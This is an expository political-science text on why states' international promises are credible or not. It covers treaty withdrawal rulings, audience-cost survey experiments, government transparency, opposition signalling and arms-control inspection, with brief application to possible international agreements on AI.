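Some courts have required a legislative vote before a government leaves an agreement. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the British government planned to give notice of withdrawal without an act of Parliament. Ministers can normally end a treaty on their own authority, but Gina Miller, an investment manager, argued that they couldn't end this one because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had given people in British law. In January 2017 the Supreme Court agreed, eight to three.

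Parliament passed a short law within two months, and the Commons approved it by 494 votes to 122. Most MPs had campaigned to remain in the EU, but few wanted to defy the referendum. The vote therefore made the exit lawful but not much less likely. The judgment also left ministers in control of treaties that don't change domestic law, such as many defence agreements.

In South Africa, a similar ruling did stop a withdrawal. In 2015 the government failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) wanted on charges including genocide. In October 2016 the government gave notice that it would leave the ICC. The opposition Democratic Alliance sued, and in February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled the notice unconstitutional. South Africa's constitution requires Parliament to approve such treaties, and the judges concluded that Parliament must also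 approve leaving one.

The withdrawal would have taken effect a year after the notice, so the government was able to cancel it that March while South Africa was still a member. It then introduced a bill to leave with Parliament's consent, but the bill never became law, even though the ruling African National Congress had a majority in Parliament. This suggests that even a legislature controlled by the government's own party can slow an exit, since a public debate gives opponents time to organise.

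### Who leaves, and what notice periods achieve

Withdrawals are rare compared with the number of memberships. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy goals diverged from those of other members, when important members had already left, and when fewer of the members were democracies. Nationalist governments were not the main cause of withdrawal.

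Huikuri and Shim cite the same study for the finding that democracies leave more often than other states. This may be because elections bring in governments with new aims. But a count of exits leaves out governments that remain members but ignore the rules, so it can't show which kind of state is more reliable.

Huikuri and Shim expected democracies to prepare for such changes when they negotiate. They examined 2,536 investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. A government can leave some of these at any time, while others bind it for five years to several decades. The strictest let a government give notice of withdrawal only during a set period, and renew automatically if it misses that period. For each treaty, Huikuri and Shim calculated how long a country would remain bound if it tried to leave the day after ratification. When the country supplying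 the capital was a democracy, this time was longer the less democratic the other country was. They found no such pattern when the supplier was an autocracy.

They explain this as a compromise. A democracy wants to bind a partner it distrusts, but the treaty also restricts the democracy's own future governments. It accepts that restriction only if it sees a serious risk that the partner will take its investors' property.

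A treaty can extend this protection beyond a country's exit. Suppose a treaty binds both countries for ten years, then lets either leave with a year's notice, and protects existing investments for ten years after that. An investor who arrives on the first day has at least 21 years of legal protection, but one who arrives in the eleventh year can count on only 11, because either government could give notice immediately. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments, protects existing ones for 20 years after a member leaves.

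The Paris Agreement's three-year rule applies again each time a country rejoins. If the United States rejoined in 2029, it could not leave before 2033, even if the president who rejoined wanted to leave. After 2033, any president could leave with a year's notice.

Notice periods are less effective at making a government perform its duties before it leaves. The United States failed to submit a mandatory emissions report in 2025, while it was still a full member of the UN climate convention. Biniaz and Galbraith observed that the country's formal departure might make little practical difference.

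A treaty's withdrawal rules work better when someone else can enforce the obligations a government had before it left. President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice in March 2018 that the Philippines would leave the International Criminal Court, which was examining killings in his campaign against drugs. The exit took effect a year later, but the court kept its authority over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025, under a president who had fallen out with the Duterte family, Philippine police arrested Duterte on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague.

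## Do voters punish leaders who break international promises?

A president who can leave a treaty without asking Congress still has to face voters. If voters would punish a leader for breaking the country's word, other governments have some reason to trust it even when the legislature can't block a withdrawal. This punishment is called an audience cost, and it is part of E, the loss at home in the inequality. Survey experiments show fairly clearly that people rate leaders lower for making empty threats. The evidence on broken agreements is more limited, and much of it suggests that voters care more about whether they like the policy than whether it breaks a promise.

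### How a public threat becomes believable

The theory originally explained how rivals in a crisis learn whether the other side is bluffing. James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, a leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

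If a leader would lose 8 by fighting and nothing by quietly dropping a demand, nobody should believe the leader's threat to fight. But if the leader makes the threat on television and would then lose 10 in public support by backing down, fighting becomes the smaller loss, and the opponent has reason to concede. A leader who would lose 20 by fighting could give the same speech, but would back down and lose 10 if the opponent refused to concede. That risk should make such leaders bluff less often, so a public threat is some evidence that the leader will fight.

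Other researchers applied this reasoning to international agreements. If voters dislike broken promises, a leader who publicly signs a trade agreement should find it harder to raise tariffs later.

The theory may not apply as well to international agreements as it does to crises. The leader who backs down in a crisis usually made the threat only a few weeks before, but an agreement can last for decades, and the leader who breaks it may have opposed it from the start. Empty threats make headlines, but many voters may never hear about a lesser breach of an agreement, such as a broken subsidy rule. Voters may also support a breach if they want the tariff that the agreement forbids.

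### Experiments on empty threats

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked more than 1,000 American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions, so only the threat differed. About 49 per cent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, and 33 per cent disapproved of the one who stayed out.

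That gap of 16 percentage points could have two causes. Some people dislike a leader who doesn't follow through, but others dislike the threat of force itself. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) separated the two in an experiment with about 940 Americans by adding a scenario in which the president made the threat and then fought. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated the test in seven democracies in early 2023. The table gives the change in approval on a seven-point scale. The first two columns of figures add up to the third, apart from rounding.

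| Sample | Threatening and fighting, compared with staying out | Threatening and backing down, compared with threatening and fighting | Threatening and backing down, compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, original | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| United States, 2023 | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Germany, 2023 | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| Israel, 2023 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Nigeria, 2023 | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
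| All seven countries, 2023 | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

In the original experiment, about 40 per cent of the total penalty came from dislike of the belligerent policy. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about inconsistency. In the 2023 American data, respondents instead rewarded a president who threatened and fought, so simply comparing a president who backed down with one who stayed out understated the penalty for backing down. The researchers suspected that the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular, though they had no firm evidence.

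People in all seven countries rated a leader lower for backing down than for fighting. But this comparison doesn't isolate inconsistency either, because one leader went to war and the other didn't. Someone who wanted the war has two reasons to be annoyed. With H as a respondent's hawkishness from 1 to 5, the estimated effect of backing down in the 2023 data was

−0.15 − 0.24H

The most dovish respondents lowered the leader's rating by about 0.4 points, and the most hawkish by about 1.35. Part of the apparent penalty for inconsistency therefore probably reflects respondents' policy preferences.

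Most treaty promises are promises of restraint, so another experiment is more relevant to them than the ones on threats. In 2015 Levy and colleagues reported that Americans also punished a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment from summer 2021. Respondents again punished a president who backed out of a military commitment, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out. If that result holds more widely, a public pledge not to do something would bind a leader less than a public threat.

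Whether voters punish a leader for breaking a predecessor's promise also depends on why they object to empty threats. If they fear for their country's reputation, they should object to anyone who damages it. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a blog post by political scientists, describes a test in which some Americans read about their own president and others about a foreign leader. They also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, although a foreign leader's empty threat doesn't harm America's reputation. People may instead object to leaders who say one thing and do another. If so, voters are unlikely to punish a new president for leaving an agreement the president always opposed.

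### What happens when the promise is a trade agreement?

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested the theory with a randomised survey experiment on trade policy, in which some respondents learned that their leader's policy broke an international agreement. He then compared people who supported free trade, opposed it or had no opinion.

Only people with no opinion on free trade reacted much to the broken agreement. This makes sense if people judge the policy first. Supporters of free trade already dislike a new tariff, so learning that it is also illegal does little to change their view. Opponents are pleased to get the tariff and forgive the breach.

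Audience costs are smaller when fewer voters hear that a leader has broken an agreement. Suppose that, in an electorate of 1,000, a tariff that breaks a trade agreement wins the leader 80 votes from people who favour protection and loses 60 from people who favour free trade, for a gain of 20. Another 250 voters have no opinion on trade, but one in five of them would turn against a leader who broke an agreement. If all 250 hear about the breach, the leader loses 50 of their votes and ends up 30 behind. If only a third hear about it, the leader loses about 17 and ends up about 3 ahead. People with no opinion on trade probably also follow trade news least.

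In *Trade Rage* (2021), Casler and Clark described to Americans a president in a dispute with China, Canada or an unnamed country with which the United States had a trade deficit. Respondents punished the president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, which voters tend to punish in a military crisis.

Agreements can still influence opinion by changing what people think of the policy. In surveys for Tingley's *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (2019), Americans were much more likely to support policies to cut emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets are non-binding. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Chaudoin's, because he measured how people react to a breach, while the Paris surveys measured support for carrying out the policy. People may also take joining Paris as a sign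 that other countries will cut emissions, which makes cuts at home seem more worthwhile. Someone who reasons this way needn't care about promises, and might lose interest in cuts at home if other countries stopped cutting.

Foreign criticism can add to the pressure on leaders to comply. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that criticism from other countries increased Americans' support for complying with the Paris climate agreement. It was more effective when the United States had partly complied. Democrats were more receptive to it than Republicans, so it may be less useful for restraining a Republican president.

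The seven-country project also tested the effect of a legal promise. Some respondents learned that torturing captured fighters would break treaties their country had joined. On average, this lowered support for torture by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, almost the same as in the original American experiment. The effect appeared in most countries, but it was small. Relative to the spread of answers, it was about two-fifths as large as the penalty for an empty threat. The test also measured only support for the policy, so it doesn't show whether people would vote against the leader who adopted it.

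### Do other governments expect the punishment?

Audience costs make a promise credible only if the other side knows about them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about a foreign leader who wanted the United States to withdraw from a military base. The leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing in some versions, and made no threat in others.

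The share of respondents who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than when there was no threat. Whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship made no significant difference. A threat also raised the share who thought an attack was likely by more than 20 points, but people might take a threat seriously for reasons unrelated to the leader's popularity.

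The survey respondents were ordinary Americans, not foreign ministers, and the history of real crises supports the theory less. One of Fearon's examples was President Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba in October 1962. But according to historical work that Takei and colleagues discuss, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, doesn't seem to have paid much attention to Kennedy's domestic position.

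In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found no crisis in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Publics that worried about national honour did so whether or not their leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats also didn't reason about audience costs in the way audience-cost theory requires. A 2012 study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises found little sign that audience costs had mattered in any of them.

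The American public was dovish in a more recent case, President Obama's handling of Syria. In August 2012 he warned that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". A year later Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin, and Obama put off air strikes in favour of a deal to remove the weapons. About two-thirds of Americans in a Pew Research Center poll approved of the delay. Many foreign policy specialists thought he had damaged American credibility, but most of the public hadn't wanted the strikes.

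Defenders of the theory reply that historians rarely see penalties large enough to deter a leader. Suppose that backing down would bring each of 100 leaders a benefit worth 5 points of support, but voters would punish half of them with a loss of 20 points and the other half with a loss of 2. Only the second half back down, so a historian sees an average penalty of 2 points, when the average across all 100 would be 11. Opponents may also give way early to a leader who plainly can't retreat, leaving no crisis to study.

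Similarly, leaders tend to break the agreements their voters care least about, or dislike, as George W. Bush did when he protected steel. A list of unpunished breaches therefore doesn't show that voters would tolerate any breach. But this argument explains missing punishments better than it explains leaders who seem not to have thought about punishment, or opponents who didn't notice it. It also does little to reassure a government whose partner belongs to the half that would lose only 2 points.

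### When supporters welcome the breach

In most of these experiments, participants had no prior feelings about the leader, or the researchers varied the leader's party at random. Real presidents have supporters who will excuse a lot and opponents who wouldn't vote for them anyway, so only the people in between can change their minds.

If 40 per cent of voters are open to persuasion and a broken promise reduces the leader's support among them by 16 points, the leader loses 6.4 points overall. If polarisation shrinks that group to 10 per cent and the reaction within it stays the same, the leader loses only 1.6 points. Polarisation can therefore reduce the leader's overall loss even if persuadable voters are just as angry.

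In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), the political scientist Rachel Myrick argues that extreme polarisation makes it harder for democracies to keep foreign policy stable from one government to the next, send believable signals to rivals and be reliable allies. This is partly because, when the opposition attacks everything the government does, voters and foreigners can't easily tell a serious breach from a routine quarrel. In a survey experiment in Britain, Myrick also found that people prompted to think about American polarisation viewed their country's relationship with the United States less favourably.

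Polarisation can also turn E negative. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 against both the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, so staying in them would have meant breaking a promise to his own voters. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll in June 2017, 59 per cent of Americans opposed his decision to leave Paris and 28 per cent supported it, but among Republicans 67 per cent supported it. Leaving would have hurt a president who depended on the average voter, but Trump depended mainly on Republicans. Kertzer and Brutger had similarly argued that the political damage from backing down from a threat varies considerably with a leader's constituency.

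When a leader's supporters want to break an agreement, foreign governments that want to save it have to give the leader a stronger incentive to comply than those supporters give to break it. The supporters may even like the breach partly because foreign governments complain about it.

Leaders can sometimes reduce voters' anger by explaining why they broke a promise. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in a 2012 experiment that a president who backed down from a threat lost less support after explaining that new information had changed the situation. Backing down is sensible if new information has removed the case for war, but any leader who controls secret intelligence can give this explanation. A government that wanted to leave an arms agreement, for example, could say it had learned that the other side was cheating.

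### Would voters defend an agreement on AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when their government breaks an international agreement on AI. The nearest evidence concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to these weapons depended heavily on context. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

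A leader who wanted to drop a limit on military AI would therefore have a persuasive excuse if they could claim that a rival was already ignoring it. Public support for the limit in an ordinary opinion poll would be weak evidence that voters would still support it after hearing that claim.

Chaudoin's results are slightly more encouraging, because the people who minded a broken agreement were those without settled views on the issue. Many people probably have no settled view on, say, how much computing power a company may use to train a model, so audience costs could be larger for AI than for trade, at least for a while. If the parties take opposite sides on AI, more voters will form firm opinions and the effect should shrink. This is a guess from one experiment on tariffs, and public views on AI may not form in the same way.

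The researchers in these experiments also tell every participant about the broken promise, so the results don't show whether voters would otherwise find out, which matters a great deal for AI agreements. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, point out that leaders can gain credibility from audience costs only if citizens have ways to learn about foreign policy failures, and that democracies differ in how well they provide them. A government that openly quits an AI agreement can expect nearly everyone to hear about it, but one that trains a forbidden model in a classified data centre may lose no support, however strongly its voters feel about keeping promises, because they may never find out.

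## How does open government help outsiders check a promise?

Openness raises q, the chance that others discover a broken promise. Foreign governments also need to know exactly what a partner promised and whether it intends to keep its word. A country can reveal only some of this information, for example by publishing every treaty it signs while hiding what its army is doing.

### Following one promise through an open government

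If a country promises to admit foreign beef that passes a health inspection, and its government publishes the agreement, exporters can read what the inspection may cover. UN members must register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, and a country can't invoke an unregistered treaty before UN bodies.

Legislative hearings help show what a government intends. If the agriculture minister assures farm-state legislators that very little imported beef will ever pass inspection, exporters are warned early. The ministry then has to write detailed rules. American agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments before it takes effect, so foreign companies can object to a test that no imported beef could pass.

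Once the rules are in force, trade statistics show how much beef is arriving. A low figure doesn't prove a breach, because shoppers may prefer local beef. An importer can sue and force the ministry to explain why it rejected a shipment. A journalist may discover that the main port has only one inspector, or an opposition politician may publish a leaked memo. Foreign companies with access to officials often hear about a problem before any of this becomes public. Cowhey thought American government gave outsiders many such ways to find out what officials were doing, and that Japan's informal guidance gave them few.

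Most of these people are watching for their own reasons, so foreign governments have much less monitoring to do themselves. The same channels are much less useful for checking on a secret weapons programme, because there are no importers who might sue, and officials can keep the budget classified and prosecute anyone who talks to the press.

### Promises that outsiders can't read

Democracies sometimes hide even the promise. Since the late 1930s, well over 90 per cent of American international agreements have been executive agreements. Congress has placed few limits on their content and has mainly asked the government to disclose them. The Case Act of 1972 gave the State Department 60 days after an agreement took effect to send it to Congress, but didn't require the department to inform the public.

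Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, investigated how well this system worked. They sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 of the memos that accompanied agreements sent to Congress between January 1989 and January 2017. They also interviewed lawyers who had worked on agreements. They concluded that the government had probably failed to report some agreements, and that even officials and congressional staff found the process opaque. The public never saw many of the agreements, and the president's legal authority to make an appreciable number of agreements was doubtful.

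A settlement between the United States and Sudan over the 1998 bombings of two American embassies, reported in October 2020, shows why open government can matter to a foreign partner. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020) described it in a shorter article with the same title. Sudan apparently had to pay hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States promised a law, which only Congress could pass, restoring Sudan's immunity from certain lawsuits. The public couldn't read the agreement, and the government had 180 days after it took effect to publish it, according to Just Security. Congress passed a law that December, but it left Sudan open to claims from victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

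A secret promise can still be useful. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy privately promised the Soviet Union that he would remove US nuclear missiles from Turkey, and they were gone by April 1963. He might not have made the promise publicly, since doing so would have angered Turkey and other allies. But American voters and legislators couldn't hold him to a promise they knew nothing about, so Soviet leaders had to rely on their own ability to retaliate or reveal the deal.

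Congress tightened the reporting law in December 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report agreements to Congress every month and publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect. The law also covers important nonbinding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2022) had documented their growing use. Six months after the new requirements began, Bradley (2024), in *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*, reported a substantial improvement but suggested further changes.

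The biggest gap is in defence and intelligence. The law exempts nonbinding agreements that officials make under military or intelligence powers, and the Defense Department alone has identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (2026). The institute was also unimpressed by what government auditors found when they reviewed the State Department's reporting under the new law. Outsiders can therefore probably read American promises about trade or fishing more easily than promises about military cooperation.

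### What an opposition party reveals

A published text doesn't show whether the government intends to keep its promise. Foreigners can discount what ministers say, because a bluffing government will also try to sound serious. Opposition politicians have different incentives from ministers.

Schultz's *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) models a crisis in which a government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force against a rival state. The rival hears both before responding, and voters later judge the parties by the result. If the government's threat is serious and likely to succeed, an opposition that objects will look foolish. If the threat is a bluff, the opposition can gain by objecting, because the government may soon have to back down. The opposition's support therefore makes a threat more believable. A government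 that expects its opponents to expose a bluff will also bluff less often, and adding an opposition to the model made war less likely.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government would carry out its threat, and the opposition supports 80 per cent of serious threats and 20 per cent of bluffs. If the opposition supports this threat, the rival should raise its estimate to 80 per cent. If the opposition objects, the rival should lower it to 20 per cent. But if polarisation leads the opposition to object to everything, the problem Myrick described, the estimate stays at 50 per cent.

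Ramsay, in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, also modelled how domestic opposition can reveal a government's private information to a rival. He quoted a complaint about the Labour Party's speeches during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Labour opposed the British government's use of force against Egypt. But opposition parties may want more than to please voters. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, assumed that the opposition controls some political resources and uses them to pull policy towards its own interests. The opposition's objections may then be attempts to win concessions, which would make them a poorer guide to the country's resolve.

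These models are about threats, but an opposition's view of an agreement also matters because the opposition may soon be in power. The Republican senators who wrote to Iran's leaders in 2015 gave them accurate information about how long America's promise in the nuclear deal might last. Openness helps governments whose promises have broad support, but it also reveals when that support is missing, which made America's promise less credible.

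### Choosing a promise that others can see

Governments with closed political systems are harder for outsiders to check, but they can partly make up for this by promising something easy to observe. The best evidence comes from monetary policy, where governments try to convince people at home and abroad that they will keep inflation low. They have a reason to break this promise because unexpected inflation can raise output for a while.

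*Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes* (Broz 2002) compared two ways of making the promise believable. One is to fix the exchange rate, for example against the dollar. Anyone can check the rate. A government that creates too much money will eventually run out of the foreign currency it needs to defend the rate and have to abandon it. The economist Richard Cooper had found that a devaluation roughly doubled a government's chance of falling.

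The other way is to give an independent central bank control of monetary policy. This leaves more freedom to respond to a recession, but outsiders can't easily tell whether ministers are privately pressuring the bank. In an open political system, other people have reasons to look for that pressure. Banks and pensioners lose money from inflation, opposition politicians want to embarrass the government, and financial journalists want a story. Broz cites President Nixon, whose "dirty tricks" against Arthur Burns, the head of the American central bank, backfired on the administration.

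Broz therefore expected closed governments to rely more on fixed exchange rates. He tested this with data on more than 100 countries from 1973 to 1995, using a score for democracy as a rough measure of openness. In his fullest model, the most autocratic countries had a 58 per cent chance of fixing their exchange rate, compared with 44 per cent for the most democratic.

He then examined inflation in 69 countries between 1973 and 1989. With P as the democracy score, from −10 to 10, the estimated effect of full legal independence for the central bank on the logarithm of inflation was

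1.05 − 0.138P

Legal central bank independence was associated with lower inflation only in countries where P, the democracy score, was above about 7.6. In less democratic countries, it was associated with higher inflation. Broz called this a puzzle and suggested that the least trustworthy governments might try hardest to advertise their central bank's independence. Fixed exchange rates were associated with lower inflation whatever the political system.

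A democracy score also reflects how competitive elections are, so it can't isolate openness. Broz got slightly stronger results with a measure of civil liberties, which is closer to what he had in mind. Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, argued that central bank independence works when there are several veto players, presumably because they can stop politicians from overriding the bank. Broz's result held when he controlled for veto players. But countries with many veto players also tend to be open, and 69 countries is a small sample for separating the two explanations.

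### Can outsiders trust the official figures?

Many promises are harder to observe than an exchange rate, so outsiders have to rely on figures from the government that made the promise. *Measuring Transparency* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2014) measures governments' willingness to release such figures by checking which ones appear in the World Bank's main collection of development data. Its index covers 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. *Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) updates the index using 228 variables. The method gives a country little credit for reporting a figure that nearly every country reports.

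In *Democracy and Transparency* (2011), Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland found that democracies released more economic data than autocracies. Their later research suggests one reason. According to Princeton SPIA's *Q&A* about their book on transparency, they found that it makes democracies more stable but may make autocracies less so. An autocrat who publishes bad economic news may help discontented citizens realise how many others are discontented too.

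This index measures whether governments release data, but the data can still be wrong. Greece, a democracy, had promised its European Union partners to keep its budget deficit within 3 per cent of national income. In the spring of 2009 it forecast a deficit of 3.7 per cent for that year. In October, weeks after the opposition won an election, the new government raised the figure to 12.5 per cent. Neither the press nor the EU's statisticians had uncovered the full deficit before the election. The new ministers had good reason to reveal it because they could blame their predecessors, and the index doesn't measure this advantage of elections.

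### When rivals misread an open debate

Foreign governments can also misunderstand what they see. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war, although war broke out in four of them. They found that openness often made matters worse, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*. Before the Six-Day War of 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's public debate in detail. The press emphasised Israeli leaders' more warlike statements but also reported that the public was divided over how to respond. Nasser had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed, and he assumed that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain.

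Finel and Lord found a similar problem in the crisis of 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over territory on the Upper Nile. Newspapers in both countries played up belligerent remarks and played down conciliatory ones, while the two governments kept talking in secret. Schultz later used the same crisis to support his theory. Leading Liberals, then in opposition, backed the British Conservative government's demand that France withdraw. Their support gave France good reason to take the demand seriously, and it withdrew. The two accounts are compatible, because newspapers lose little by exaggerating, while a party leader who endorses a war may lose votes over it at the next election. Foreign observers should therefore pay more attention to people who will suffer if they are wrong.

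Confusing signals can also come from inside the government. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) used sources from six countries to show how bureaucracy degraded India's communication in negotiations with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965.

Studying only crises can exaggerate the dangers of openness, because it leaves out disputes that openness helped to settle early. *What you don't know can hurt you*, which covers conflicts from 1982 to 1999, argues that governments that give foreign journalists more access are less likely to start a conflict. Finel and Lord themselves thought that transparency might be good on balance. Their evidence comes from fast-moving crises, whereas a trading partner who misreads a debate about beef inspections has months to ask for an explanation.

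### Negotiating behind closed doors

Openness can also prevent governments from reaching an agreement. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used game theory to compare negotiations that the public can watch with those where it sees only the result. Suppose a trade negotiator knows that the other side will never offer more than 5, but voters at home hope for 8. Voters also suspect that some negotiators care more about foreign companies than about them and would happily accept 5. If the talks are public, even a loyal negotiator may demand 8 to avoid suspicion, and the talks may collapse. In private, the negotiator can accept 5 and defend the deal as the best available.

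Negotiators may also posture to seem competent. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the people a negotiator represents can't tell how well the negotiator judges the other side. When those people can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to hide their weakness.

Governments in a WTO dispute first try to settle it in private consultations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, which examines trade in the disputed products, argues that this privacy lets them make deals at other countries' expense. For example, a country accused of blocking imports might settle by buying more from the country that complained and less from everyone else.

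A reasonable compromise is to negotiate in private and publish the result. Negotiators can then explore concessions without public scrutiny, and voters, legislators and other countries can still find out what the government promised. This compromise works less well if legislators see nothing until they have to vote.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

When a country's own openness isn't enough, governments can agree on verification. Inspectors who can go anywhere at any time could in principle detect almost any forbidden weapons programme. But Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such inspectors would also learn where the country keeps its other weapons and how well it guards them, which could help the inspectors' side win a war. A country may therefore refuse inspections even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

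In their model, one state might secretly develop a weapon and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, W is what the weapon would be worth and k is the cost of trying. S is the most the state can gain from the agreement. The state loses S if the other side catches the programme, or if the programme succeeds and the weapon becomes known. τ is the chance that the other side catches an unfinished programme.

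With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, W = 30 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 5, and τ must be at least 0.375. Satellites and spies that would detect the programme only 20 per cent of the time are therefore not enough. Inspections could raise τ, but if τ above 0.5 would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement, the agreement works only when τ is between 0.375 and 0.5. If the programme could succeed faster, with λ at 0.3, τ would have to be at least 0.71. That is above the 0.5 limit, so no level of inspection would be acceptable to both sides.

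Iraq in the 1990s was probably in that position. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of their meetings, Saddam and senior officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

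Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this dilemma. That is hard to establish, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But the case is a good reason not to treat refusing inspections as proof of cheating.

### When a workable middle exists

Outsiders can check some promises without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because each could see what the others were building. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The powers did not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964. Better satellites later let each side count the other's missile silos, which made the agreements of 1972 possible.

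Where inspection is necessary, negotiators can limit what it reveals. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were hard for satellites to find because they moved around on launchers. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, the United States planned to use a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also become less worried about inspections, because they had concluded that their generals opposed them largely to hide waste and incompetence.

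An independent body could also inspect a country and report only whether it was complying, if both sides trusted it to keep everything else secret. Even an accurate report of cheating can do harm, though. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, cite research on tax and alcohol laws in which people became less law-abiding after learning how many others broke the rules. Governments might react similarly to news of widespread violations. A government that publishes its evidence may also expose the spy or satellite that collected it, making the next violation harder to detect.

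Domestic openness can make inspection safer. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors have fewer secrets left to discover if a free press already reports on the armed forces and civilian companies own the relevant sites. Their historical cases don't test this directly, and one fits it poorly. Interwar Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, but it still opposed inspections of its land and air forces. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

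Where a country keeps its military secrets probably matters more than how open it is in general. Inspectors can visit a large civilian uranium plant without learning much about a country's defences, but checking that nobody is turning the uranium into bombs could require access to many military bases. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) emphasise that technologies with both civilian and military uses are especially hard to check when the two uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both sectors. Inspectors then have to look closely at many sites, including some that a government has good reasons to keep closed. AI has both features, but a government might still let inspectors count the chips in a data centre if they couldn't see what the chips were computing.

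## Do democracies keep more of their promises than autocracies?

Democracies are more likely than autocracies to have competitive elections, a legislature that can refuse the leader, and a free press. If these institutions make promises more reliable, democracies should have the better record. In some fields they do, but a raw count of kept and broken promises is a poor guide because of the selection problem.

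### Easy promises and hard ones

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, among others, argued that states keep most of their agreements with hardly any threat of punishment. In their view, breaches mostly come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and should be met with help and discussion more than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but doubted that this showed enforcement was unnecessary.

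They imagined a school board member who wants to prove that cutting the music budget did no harm. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

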